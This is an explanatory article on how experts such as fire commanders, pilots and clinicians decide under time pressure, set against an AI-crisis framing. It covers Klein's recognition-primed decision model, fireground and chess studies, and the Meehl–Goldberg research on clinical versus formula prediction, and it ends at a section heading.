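# Human decision-making under extreme time pressure, and what it means for AI crises

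## Deciding in seconds or minutes, and how it is studied

People decide under time pressure when they have less time than they need to consider a choice fully. Fire officers, pilots, intensive-care nurses, warship crews and control-room operators do this at work, often with lives at stake and with incomplete or wrong information. Psychologists and engineers study how they do it, both to train and equip them better and to find out how far anyone should rely on such fast judgements. The same question now arises for an AI crisis, a fast-moving event in which AI systems cause or threaten serious harm and people must act before the facts are clear.

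A fire lieutenant described one such decision to the psychologist Gary Klein. As Hong and Levent retell it in *JDM Under Pressure*, a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and lay semi-conscious on a metal fence below. The lieutenant considered a rescue harness, but when he pictured his crew snapping it on, he realised that she might fall while they did so. He pictured them attaching it from the back and saw the same danger. He then thought of a ladder belt, a strong belt that firefighters use, and decided to hoist her with that. The decision took about a minute. During the lift, he realised that ladder belts fit bulkier people. The woman fell, and the team waiting below with a ladder caught her.

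The lieutenant did several kinds of work in that minute. He noticed cues, which are perceptible signs that carry information about a situation, such as the woman's position and her half-conscious state. Situation assessment means working out what is happening, in this case that any handling might tip her off the fence. He chose what to do by mental simulation, which is imagining how an action would unfold in order to find its flaws, and then he acted. He checked throughout, first in his imagination and then during the lift itself, which exposed a fault he had not foreseen. It helps to keep these parts separate because an officer who misreads the situation can choose a response that fits his reading very well but not what is actually happening.

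### Time pressure and stress

The lieutenant was under time pressure because the woman might fall while he was thinking, even though nobody had set him a deadline. Payne, Bettman and Luce, in *When time is money* (1996), studied this kind of pressure, in which delay makes the outcome worse. Many laboratory experiments impose a time limit instead. In both cases, the pressure depends on the gap between the time available and the time needed, so a person who needs less time is under less pressure from the same event.

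Stress is the bodily and mental reaction to a threat or demand that seems greater than a person can handle, and it doesn't depend simply on how much time people have. In a route-planning experiment, *How much time to figure out how to get where?* (2025), people with less total time reported no more stress than others, but people who received messages urging them to hurry did. In a flight-simulator study, *Sensory processing sensitivity predicts pilot decision time via indecisiveness* (2026), riskier conditions raised participants' felt stress but barely changed their decision times, which rose from about 12 to 13 seconds in one group and from 15 to 16 in another.

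Stress and time pressure can still do harm together. In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025), Doroc, Yadav and Murawski put 42 university students through a mock job interview and an arithmetic test in front of unresponsive observers, and on another day through a version without the stressful parts. The students also made 72 decisions, each with a definite right answer, about whether some combination of items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers' own account of the results, *How does stress affect decision making?* (Open Forum, 2026), reports that stress without time pressure had no effect on the quality of decisions. With time pressure, stressed students said "no" more often, and their accuracy on problems where the target was reachable fell from 83 to 57 per cent, not much better than guessing.

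These figures are provisional. The researchers decided to make the comparison only after noticing that students had run out of time on about a third of the decisions, and those decisions may have differed from the rest in other ways. According to the abstract of the study's preprint, higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol were linked to both more frequent time pressure and worse decisions. Stress may therefore have caused some of the time pressure that made it harmful.

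### Three ways to adapt to a deadline

A person facing a shorter deadline can work through the same information faster, use less of it, or change strategy. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) examined when changing strategy helps and which of these responses people use.

They began with a computer simulation of ten rules for choosing among options. The most thorough rule scores every option on every attribute, multiplies each score by the importance of the attribute, adds up the results and takes the highest total. A cruder rule, elimination by aspects, starts with the most important attribute, drops every option that falls below a cutoff on it, and moves to the next attribute until one option remains. Payne and colleagues counted the elementary mental steps that each rule requires, such as reading a value or comparing two of them, and simulated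 time pressure by capping the count. They scored each rule by how much of the possible gain over a random choice it captured:

relative accuracy = (V_rule − V_random) / (V_thorough − V_random)

Here V is the weighted value of the chosen option. The thorough rule scores 1 by definition when time is unlimited. Under a cap of 50 steps, its score fell to about 0.2 in one type of problem, while that of elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Someone who starts on the thorough rule and runs out of time will have examined a few options in detail but none of the others.

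Experiments then tested whether people adjust in the same direction. Sixteen undergraduates chose among gambles worth up to $9.99, four to a screen. The payoffs and probabilities were hidden in boxes that opened only under the mouse pointer, so the software could record what each student looked at, for how long and in what order. Under a 15-second limit, the students spent 0.49 seconds on each item instead of 0.67 and opened about 17 boxes instead of 35. They spent slightly more of their viewing time on the most likely outcome (40 per cent, up from 37) and shifted slightly towards comparing all the gambles on one attribute at a time. In another experiment, ten students given 25 seconds also worked faster and opened fewer boxes, but they focused only marginally more on the most likely outcome and showed no change of strategy.

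Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then become selective, and switch strategy only when the pressure is severe. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two small groups of students, and the direct measure of a strategy switch narrowly missed statistical significance. Their finding about practice is just as important. The 15-second limit made choices worse mainly in the first half of the session, and by the second half the students did about as well with the limit as without it.

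A later eye-tracking experiment, reported in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026), supports the point about using less information, since people under time pressure also searched less. Summers (2020), who studied managers at work, expected that they might also challenge or ignore the deadline, which the students in the gambling study could not do. This option is relevant when a person, rather than an event such as a fire, set the deadline.

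In the simulation, the rules that worked best under severe time pressure involved at least a quick look at every option. The lieutenant instead considered one option at a time during the rescue and took the first that seemed workable, a strategy known as satisficing. Satisficing did badly in the simulation once the researchers had removed the plainly inferior options, but the simulated options came in no meaningful order. If experience brings a good option to mind first, a person loses little by stopping there, and the question becomes where that first option comes from.

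### Skills, rules and knowledge

How people decide in seconds or minutes depends a good deal on how familiar the situation is. The best-known account of this is *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) by Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at a Danish atomic-energy laboratory. He had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits, as Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts. He distinguished three levels of behaviour.

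Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, as in cycling or handwriting. Adjustments take fractions of a second, and the person usually can't say how they make them. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, instruction or even a recipe. For example, an operator recognises a pattern of alarms and starts the matching emergency procedure, typically within seconds or about a minute. People can generally report the rules they follow.

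People use knowledge-based behaviour when no stored rule fits. They have to state a goal, reason from a mental model of how the system works, and test possible plans in thought or by trial. Diagnosing a fault that nobody has seen before, for example, can take many minutes or hours. This slow, effortful reasoning is called deliberation, and a short deadline leaves little or no time for it. The time scales are only rough because training shifts the boundaries. A veteran may already have a rule for a problem that a novice must reason through.

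Rasmussen illustrated how hard it is to move from rules to reasoning with testimony from the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. One operator explained that he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, and that the procedure covered only accidents the designers had anticipated. Another described the crew trying to work out which of several procedures to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening. The operators kept relying on rules, the faster mode, after it had stopped being useful. In Rasmussen's vocabulary, they read the gauge as a sign, which triggers a known action, when they needed to read it as a symbol, which they could reason with.

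### From chess to the fireground

The idea that experts carry a large store of familiar situations comes from research on chess. In work first published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed that grandmasters usually found the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often didn't consider the best ones. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon described this as a perceptual skill. They estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Simon later concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), trace field research on expert decisions back to this work.

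In the mid-1980s, Klein and his colleagues studied how fireground commanders make decisions. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) describes their first study, which covered 156 decision points in more than 30 difficult incidents. Commanders made over 80 per cent of the decisions in less than a minute. They usually generated only one option, although the researchers had expected them to narrow their options to two and compare them. Klein's team called this a recognition-primed decision, in which a person recognises a situation as familiar and takes the first action that seems workable.

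The US Army's research institute for the behavioural sciences began funding such studies in 1985, and the Navy started its own programme after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In 1989 the Army institute was the sole sponsor of a meeting in Dayton, Ohio, of about 30 researchers who studied firefighters, naval and army officers, nuclear plant controllers and others. Naturalistic decision research, the study of how experienced people decide in real or realistic settings, got its name and research agenda from that meeting.

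### What each method can show

Much of this research relies on interviews about past incidents. The interviewer takes an expert back through a case and asks what they saw, expected and considered at each point. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but who could not at first explain how. By asking about specific cases, researchers identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Interviews are good for discovering such cues but much weaker as proof of how someone decided, since people often explain their own choices inaccurately and may remember a confused minute as more orderly than it was.

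Observers and recordings in the field avoid some of that reconstruction. They can capture the order of events, how long each step took and what people said to one another, but not what would have happened if the commander had chosen differently. Nobody can repeat the same fire with another officer in charge.

A simulator makes that repetition possible. Researchers can give the same engine failure to twenty crews, vary one feature of it and compare the responses, though the crews know that the aircraft cannot crash. Laboratory tasks are even less realistic, but they give researchers more control. With random assignment and a known right answer, an experimenter can show that time pressure caused errors. *The impact of time pressure on decision-making and visual search characteristics* (2025), a study of college basketball players, found that time pressure reduced the accuracy of both experts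 and novices, although the experts stayed relatively accurate. An interview study could hardly establish that effect, because it has no matching decisions made without time pressure.

Researchers have argued over which methods to use. In 1997 Klein wrote that artificial tasks with inexperienced subjects do not yield useful findings. He was criticizing, among others, heuristics-and-biases research, which mostly uses experiments to study mental shortcuts and the systematic errors they produce. In 2009, writing with Daniel Kahneman, a founder of that school, he agreed that it was a caricature to say such errors appear only in the laboratory. The later position is better. Field studies are the best way to learn which cues experts use, but controlled comparisons are needed to learn how often the experts are right.

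### What counts as a good decision

A decision can be "right" in several senses, and the simplest is that it worked. The overpass rescue was right in this sense because the team caught the woman. But they caught her because someone had placed a ladder below, and the belt was a mistake. Outcomes depend on luck and other people's precautions as well as judgement, so a single success is weak evidence of good judgement, though a long record of successes is stronger evidence.

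Naturalistic researchers mostly use a second standard, comparison with the best people in the same profession. If colleagues agree that a fire would have spread less with another captain in charge, the other captain counts as the expert. This standard suits work in which no formula gives the correct answer, but everyone in a profession can overlook the same thing.

Heuristics-and-biases researchers prefer to ask whether a decision made the best possible use of the information available, often by comparing it with a statistical model that had the same facts. A person can meet the second standard and still fail this harder one. Kahneman and Klein point out that experienced clinicians may predict better than novices but worse than a simple formula. In the overpass case, it would count against the lieutenant that he could have known the size of a ladder belt, though he may not have been able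 to recall it within that minute. The two schools disagree partly because they judge the same performance by different standards.

There are four competing views of fast decisions. Defenders of expert recognition hold that experienced people usually find a workable action quickly, without comparing options, because they have seen enough similar cases. Sceptics reply that a mistaken judgement can feel just as convincing as a sound one, so confidence in a judgement is a poor reason to trust it. A third group wants people to decide as much as possible in advance, while they still have time to think, by setting procedures and agreeing on triggers for action. Critics of automation argue that people who mostly supervise a machine lose the practice and attention they will need when it fails.

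## The case for expert recognition

Klein argues that under time pressure, experienced people do better to rely on recognition than to compare options formally, because comparison takes time and requires clear goals and consistent information. A commander at a fire rarely has any of these. The argument depends mostly on the quality of the first option that comes to mind.

The idea grew out of interviews that did not go as planned. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), a fire chief began the first one by telling Klein that he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes another officer who insisted on the same thing, then talked through an ordinary house fire. He had parked the truck, got out the hoses and gone in. When Klein asked why he hadn't sprayed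 water from outside, the officer answered that this would obviously have pushed the fire deeper into the house. He had taken in the nature of the fire, the structure of the house and the distance to other buildings without feeling that he had a choice. Klein still counts this as a decision, because someone with less experience might have done something else.

### Recognition, diagnosis and mental simulation

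In the recognition-primed decision model, a person who recognises a situation also knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what action is typical. The expectations let people notice when they are wrong. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a commander who aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke in a plastics factory. He expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the heart of the fire. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

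The model has three variants. In the simplest, which Klein thinks is probably also the most common, the person recognises the situation and carries out the typical action at once, like the officer who took his hoses into the house.

People turn to diagnosis when the situation is unclear from the start or when something violates their expectations. They try to build a story that explains what they have seen, and if two stories could explain it, they judge which is more consistent and plausible. At one apartment building, a commander expected a rubbish fire in the basement and found flames climbing the laundry chute. He sent a hose to the second floor to hit the fire from above. Then he learned that the fire had already passed the third floor, and he saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front of the building. He reasoned that the fire must have run up the chute to the fourth floor, hit the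 ceiling and spread along the hall. Because of this new explanation, he changed his main aim from putting out the fire to getting people out, and he called for more crews.

In the remaining variant, the person understands the situation but isn't sure the typical action will work, so they test it by mental simulation. If they find a flaw, they try to repair it, and if they can't, they consider the next most typical action. The leader of a rescue squad used mental simulation at a car crash where an unconscious driver was trapped and none of the doors would open. His colleagues were shouting for the hydraulic cutter, which was the standard procedure. He had noticed that the roof supports were severed, and thought the crew could push the roof off and lift the driver out. He spent a few seconds imagining the lift, including the angle and how to support the man's back, and ran through it at least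 once more before giving the order, and the rescue succeeded.

Mental simulation explains how someone can judge an option without comparing it with others. They imagine carrying it out in the situation they face and check whether it would work. Klein thinks this also has an advantage over picking the best option from a list, because someone who imagines carrying out a plan may find a weakness and fix it.

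The model also fills a gap in the older idea of satisficing. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea, did not explain how people could find a workable option without generating a great many. In Klein's model, experience leads people to consider the most typical action first, whereas the options in Payne and colleagues' simulation had no such order.

### A captain in a burning house

The 1988 report's best example of recognition going wrong and then correcting itself is an incident that began as a routine house fire. A captain led his men into the ground floor of a house that had smoke but no visible flames. They found flames shooting up from one spot in an adjoining room, and he ordered them to put water on the fire.

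Up to this point the captain was making a simple match. The flames were the cue, putting them out was the goal, and water was the typical action. He expected the room to cool, but it stayed unusually hot, and it was unusually quiet. He could sense both because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open. He had no idea what was going on, but he told his men to get out, and soon afterwards part of the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement beneath them, which is why the water had no effect and the room was both hot and quiet.

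The captain credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues suggest that the mismatch itself was the cue, because he knew from experience how heat, sound and water normally go together and this fire did not fit. A novice with no firm idea of how a room should respond might have kept spraying. In the model's terms, the captain began a diagnosis and acted before he had finished it. Probably the most attractive feature of Klein's account is that experience gave the captain his first reading of the fire and also warned him that it was wrong. However, the researchers found only three decisions out of 156 in which a mismatch prompted someone to reassess.

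The captain was recalling events from ten years earlier, and the report contains two versions of them. In the shorter one, he orders the crew out and the floor collapses within a minute of their leaving. In the longer one, the men shouted as they left that a colleague called Jack was missing. The captain himself had sent Jack outside for a break, but he now believed Jack was lost and stayed behind. He was at the window asking about Jack and calling for another hose when the floor of the adjoining room gave way, and he escaped by jumping out. Both versions support the claim that he noticed something wrong before he could explain it, but the shorter one leaves out a misunderstanding that could have killed him.

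### Counting decisions on the fireground

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers from several American fire departments. The officers had an average of 23 years' experience, and all had at least 12. They described 32 incidents, most of them fires, which the researchers had chosen because they were difficult or unusual. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and asked about every decision point, meaning any moment when the officer could have acted differently.

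At 127 of the 156 decision points, or 81 per cent, officers decided by recognising a familiar type of situation. At 11 they had to invent an option, and at 18, just under 12 per cent, they consciously compared options. (The discussion in the same report gives 16 comparisons, which makes little difference.) Even when comparing, nobody weighed every advantage and disadvantage. One commander had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and he could send him up what was left of the staircase or bring in a ladder. He chose the ladder because it was safer.

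Klein later wrote that commanders made over 80 per cent of the decisions in less than a minute, but the original report gives 78 per cent. The share rises to 87 per cent (116 of 134) if we exclude a fire at an oil pumping station that took a week to contain. The officers found such short times hard to estimate, and the researchers coded answers such as "immediately" as less than a minute. More importantly, the estimates cover only the choice of action, not the time spent assessing the situation, which the researchers thought was often the most important part of the decision.

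Their definition of a decision also somewhat favours the model. Officers usually couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried and sometimes suggested options themselves. A moment when the officer saw only one option could therefore count as a decision made without comparison. The 81 per cent would be lower if the researchers had counted only the moments that felt like choices to the officers.

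Other features of the study favored the opposite result. The researchers expected to find that officers compared options, and they asked about rules and deliberation first. They also picked hard cases, in which people would have the most reason to compare them. The officers firmly denied having considered the alternatives that the interviewers suggested, so they were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

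The pumping-station fire is useful evidence because the fire chiefs who fought it had never seen anything like it. They came from six small towns and faced a wall of burning oil more than 50 feet high, with little foam and no water at the site. They spent two days trying to work out what to do. "Our heads were like stone," one commander said. They took a third day off to plan, and eventually brought in consultants who had fought fires on this scale and saw at once what was needed. The chiefs compared or invented options in 12 of the 22 decisions that the researchers recorded there, against 17 of 134 elsewhere. The model predicts this for people without relevant experience, although the chiefs also had more time and usually decided in groups, which may have encouraged discussion.

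Later studies found the same habit in other professions. On US Navy cruisers equipped with the Aegis air-defence system, commanding officers and the tactical action officers who direct the ship's weapons relied mainly on recognition during real incidents. According to Klein, they compared options less than 5 per cent of the time. Across studies of tank platoon leaders, firefighters, military planners and design engineers, he reports that the model accounted for between 50 and 95 per cent of experienced people's decisions. The design engineers were not under much time pressure, which suggests that experts rely on recognition even when they aren't rushed.

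### Filming commanders at work

All the fireground figures come from officers' memories, and an officer who weighed two options for a few seconds may remember only the one he took. The 1988 report acknowledges this risk and treats the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model.

Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, avoided much of the problem by filming. They fitted head-mounted cameras to 23 incident commanders from six British fire and rescue services and recorded 33 incidents, including house fires, road crashes and storm damage. The commanders had almost 14 years of command experience on average, though one had only 15 months. Two of the researchers, who were experienced incident commanders themselves, coded what each commander did as one of three activities:

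- situation assessment, such as remarking that there was no smoke at the back of a house
- plan formulation, such as working out how to contain the smoke and what to do if that failed
- plan execution, such as ordering the crew to turn on a fan and open the windows

Within 24 hours, each commander watched the film and explained what they had been thinking, and the researchers used these explanations to check their coding. When both researchers coded the same three excerpts, they agreed on more than 95 per cent of the sequence. Official guidance at the time assumed that commanders assess the situation, make a plan and then carry it out, so the researchers calculated how often each activity actually followed another.

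The commanders mostly skipped planning. In 27 of the 33 incidents, they went straight from their first assessment to action. Across the first incident for each commander, the probability that action would follow an assessment was 0.78. An average incident contained about 41 spells of assessment, 17 of action and fewer than 6 of planning. When commanders did make a plan, they were about as likely to go back and look for more information as to carry it out. Those with longer experience in their current role were more likely to carry it out.

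The footage largely answers the objection that interviewees had tidied up their memories. Cameras recorded the sequence as it happened, in another country and almost thirty years after Klein's interviews, and explicit planning was still rare. A commander might have silently compared two actions in a second or two without the footage showing it, but long deliberation would have been hard to miss.

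The film gives much weaker support to Klein's explanation of why people skip the planning. Commanders seldom showed signs of anticipating how the situation would develop or what their actions would lead to, which is what mental simulation involves. If commanders recognize situations by matching them to past experience, the more experienced ones should arguably have gone straight to action more often. The researchers found no such relationship, though they point out that nearly everyone went straight to action, which left little variation to explain. They also suggest a simpler possibility, that familiar cues trigger whatever a person did in similar circumstances before. On film, a commander acting out of habit may look the same as one who has understood the situation and knows what to expect.

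### Whether a workable option is good enough

Cohen-Hatton and colleagues did not assess whether the commanders decided well. Neither did the original fireground study, though its interviewers noted some errors of judgement. The Aegis figure also describes only how officers decided. Critics can therefore accept that experts rarely compare options and still object that "workable" is a low standard.

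The overpass rescue supports them. The lieutenant did not realise that he could have tied a rope to the woman's wrists until she had slipped out of the ladder belt. Firefighters no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool, so he had not considered using one. Someone who takes the first option that passes a mental test will miss a better one that their experience has made slower to come to mind.

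Recognition can also supply the wrong goal. Klein and colleagues warn that fire commanders tend to keep fighting a fire for too long because they are used to putting fires out. When a restaurant fire spread through a downtown high-rise, the commander gave up on that building and several others and moved his crews to the alleys, where they could stop it. A subordinate disagreed sharply and wanted to keep attacking the original fire, which the commander thought would have exposed the whole block to the fire.

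Klein defends acting on the first option a commander thinks of because finding a better one takes time, and the fire grows in the meantime. One commander was walking round a burning factory when he saw flames coming through a wall, and he ordered his crew to aim their hoses there without finishing his inspection. At a restaurant, another commander went down to a lower basement to look at the fire before he ordered any hoses, then had to make his way back up several flights of stairs and lead the crew down. A slightly better plan would not have been worth that delay. Klein's defence succeeds only if the first option is usually sound.

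The most direct test of that comes from chess, where grandmasters can judge a move independently. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995), Klein, Wolf and colleagues gave 16 skilled players four difficult positions each and asked them to think aloud while looking for a good move. The researchers recorded the first move each player mentioned, whatever the player eventually chose. Panels of grandmasters had already analysed the games the positions came from and awarded points to every move they considered playable.

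| | Earned grandmaster points | Earned none | Share earning points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moves mentioned | 41 of 64 | 23 of 64 | 64 per cent |
| All legal moves | 20 of 124 | 104 of 124 | 16 per cent |

Players who picked at random would have hit on a playable move about ten times, so experience plainly helped the players a great deal before they had compared any options. But more than a third of the first moves earned nothing. A chess player who has time can look again, though longer thinking may not improve the final choice, while a commander may already have sent a crew in. Chess players can also see the whole board, whereas the captain in the burning house could not see the basement.

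In a more recent chess experiment, Raab et al. asked players for their intuitive choice, other moves worth considering and their final best choice. Among lower-rated players, the first move was not clearly better than the others they thought of, and the first move's advantage seems to become reliable only at higher levels of skill. Even so, the players' intuitive choices were no worse than their deliberate ones. For someone of middling skill, then, thinking longer doesn't necessarily produce a better idea than the first.

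These results justify a narrower version of Klein's claim. A highly skilled person's first option is much better than chance and often good enough to act on when delay is harmful, but it is wrong often enough that they should check it whenever they have a few seconds. The mental simulation in Klein's model is one such check.

### When to compare options instead

Klein lists eight conditions, four that favour recognition and four that favour systematic comparison. He has never claimed that people should always go with the first workable option.

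| Favours recognition | Favours comparing options |
|---|---|
| Time is short | People must justify the choice to others |
| The decision-maker is experienced | Team members with different priorities disagree |
| Conditions keep changing | They need the best option, and a workable one won't do |
| Goals are ill-defined | The problem requires complex calculation |

Comparing options also makes more sense for people who have ample time or little experience. Klein's example is the choice of a new type of bullet for the Denver police, which had to satisfy both officers and citizens. Nobody was in a hurry, the problem was stable, and few of those involved were experts.

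Klein presented his list of conditions as speculation, and it does not tell people what to do when the conditions conflict. For a novice in an emergency, inexperience favours comparing options, but the deadline rules it out. Klein concedes that comparison probably won't save novices then, because they lack the time and are likely to make mistakes in doing it. When he looked through 25 decisions that had been labelled poor, lack of experience was by far the most common cause. The model therefore offers little to novices, who most need help, beyond the advice to gain experience or find someone who has it. Even long experience helps only if the work has stable patterns and gives people a chance to learn them, two conditions that Klein later agreed on with Daniel Kahneman.

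Klein also argues that a hard choice often matters less than it seems. If one option is clearly better, people will see it without a formal analysis, and if two are so close that they can't decide, either will usually do. This advice is sensible when the decision-maker understands both options, but risky when they look equal only because a crucial fact is missing, as the location of the fire was for the captain. Some of the 25 poor decisions resulted from a lack of timely information. In others, the person had all the information but explained away each sign that their reading of the situation was wrong, so the story-building in Klein's model can also keep people from recognizing a mistake.

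Klein and colleagues expected people under time pressure to benefit more from tools that show them what is happening than from tools that list options. They predicted that people would ignore a list of options or make worse decisions with it. This was a hypothesis, but it follows from the rest of their account. If an expert's action depends on how they read the situation, misreading it will do more damage than overlooking an option.

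The British films give reason to doubt that experts switch methods when conditions change. In nine of the incidents, the risk was high but the commander had time to think. In one, a driver was trapped in an overturned car but was not seriously injured, so the crew could work slowly to protect his neck and back. Commanders in these incidents still usually went straight from assessment to action, much as they did when time was short. They may have known such cases so well that a plan would have added nothing, or they may have acted quickly out of habit when they had time to plan.

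## The case against trusting confidence

Sceptics accept that an expert's first reading of a situation is sometimes brilliant, but argue that people cannot tell a sound reading from a faulty one by how certain it feels. Most of their evidence comes from professionals who were in no hurry, such as psychologists predicting how patients and army recruits would turn out.

### Soldiers at a wall

In the mid-1950s Daniel Kahneman helped the Israeli army choose candidates for officer training. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of the tests. Eight strangers without insignia had to carry a long log to a wall about six feet high and get everyone to the other side. If anyone touched the wall, or the log touched the wall or the ground, they had to start again. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who stopped trying after the others rejected his idea, and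 who stepped forward when the exhausted group had to start over. They then graded each man's capacity to lead. Their observations usually fitted together well, and they felt completely confident in the grades.

Every few months the two assessors compared their forecasts with the opinions of commanders at the officer-training school. The forecasts were only slightly better than blind guesses, yet the assessors felt as sure as before about their impressions of the next group of candidates. Kahneman compared this to an optical illusion, which still looks real to someone who knows it is false. He called it the illusion of validity, meaning confidence that a judgement's accuracy does not justify.

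He explains that people feel sure when a coherent story comes to mind easily, even if they have little evidence for it. An hour at the wall gave the assessors a clear story about each man, but it left out almost everything that would affect his career. Even what they saw in that hour was partly luck, since a man might take the lead because he happened to be standing near the wall. The army had also asked them how each man would perform in training and combat, but they answered the easier question of how he had performed that day.

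Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called mental shortcuts of this kind heuristics. They thought heuristics were generally useful but liable to cause severe and systematic errors, and they found that training offered limited protection. In their first study, experienced researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, said how many participants they would want in various experiments. They chose badly when they followed their intuition, even though they knew the rules for working out the answer.

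People could catch many of these errors by checking, but often they don't. Kahneman and Klein cite a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks the ball costs 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half of the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT got it wrong, as did about 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones. The defence of expert recognition relies on people testing their first idea before they act on it, but they have little reason to test one that feels obviously right.

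### The clinician and the formula

The sceptical tradition began with Paul Meehl, an American psychologist whose 1954 book compared two ways of turning information into a prediction. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* defines the first, clinical prediction, as a person thinking the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the second, mechanical or statistical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The equations predicted better than the human judges in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the judges had. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians discussing an individual case forgot to ask how common the outcome was in general.

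Inconsistency is another reason not to trust confident judgements, and Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, found a way to measure how much it reduces accuracy. In his data, 29 clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg could check the ratings because all the patients had already been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis.

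For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. He did not use the diagnoses to fit it, so the equation could only imitate the psychologist. Yet 25 of the 29 equations matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. When he fitted the equations to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

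The margin was small. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical equation's had 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Goldberg's algebra shows where the difference comes from:

r_model = G × R_e

r_clinician = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

R_e is how well the best linear equation predicts the diagnosis (0.46 here), and G is how closely the clinician's weighting of the scales agrees with that equation's (0.68). R_s is how closely the clinician's ratings follow their own equation (0.77). C represents any valid insight in the ratings that a linear equation cannot express (0.08). Multiplying G by R_e gives the model's 0.31. The clinicians' departures from their own rule reduced this to about 0.24, and their extra insight restored a little under 0.05. They saw something in the profiles that the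 equations missed, but gained slightly less from it than they lost through the lapses that Goldberg attributes to boredom, fatigue and distraction.

Kahneman and Klein seem to overstate the case when they call this kind of noise the only plausible explanation of the result. A simple formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two others reached 0.44, so perfect consistency would have closed only a small part of the gap between the typical psychologist and a good formula. The psychologists also gave the scales the wrong weights. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even linear models with random weights did better than real judges. If so, an equation may do better than an expert because it combines the evidence the same way every time, and the expert's particular weighting may contribute very little.

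Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also helped, giving a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses. Fitting an equation to the average did not improve it further, presumably because one person's lapses had already cancelled out another's. But this required all 29 to judge every patient, which is rarely possible when a decision is urgent.

Kahneman had tried a more practical remedy in the army. He wrote a fixed set of questions for interviewers and had them score each recruit on separate criteria instead of forming a general impression, as they had before. The interviewers almost mutinied. "You are turning us into robots," one said, as Kahneman recalled to Duke in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*. The army later found that the system led to better assignments, though The Wall Street Journal's *Daniel Kahneman* attributes this to Kahneman himself.

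### What 136 studies covered

The largest of these comparisons, Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), reviewed 136 studies. By Kahneman and Klein's count, mechanical prediction was better in 63 of them, clinicians were better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Grove and colleagues found that mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. A formula therefore usually does at least as well as a professional, but in more than half of these studies it did no better. When the two do equally well, the formula can still be the better choice because it costs less to use.

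Most of the studies came from clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas had a large advantage in tasks such as predicting college grades, job turnover, suicide attempts, juvenile delinquency and the length of a stay in a psychiatric hospital, and detecting throat infections and faked illness. The review excluded predictions about things other than people, such as the weather.

These studies don't closely resemble a fire officer's work. Someone had already collected the information, and the studies compared how well clinicians and formulas combined it. An officer has to find the information first, decide what matters and perhaps change position to see more. Most of the tasks also involved outcomes that were hard for anyone to predict. Kahneman and Klein point out that the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. They know of no clear case in this research where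 clinicians missed a strong, reliable cue that a formula used. People generally learn such cues if they get enough practice and quick feedback.

A formula also needs a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and conditions that won't soon change. Lenders have all of these, and Kahneman and Klein report that formulas have made decisions on personal loans faster, cheaper and fairer. A commander at an unusual fire may have none of them. Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to do much better than people at two extremes. One is work where the cues are so weak that only perfect consistency can exploit them. The other is work so predictable that people fail mainly through lapses of attention, such as running an airport's automatic trains.

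Two of the sceptics' findings also apply in emergencies. Officers may judge the same scene differently on different days, and they may feel certain when they are wrong. The 136 studies cannot establish how often either happens on a fireground.

### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

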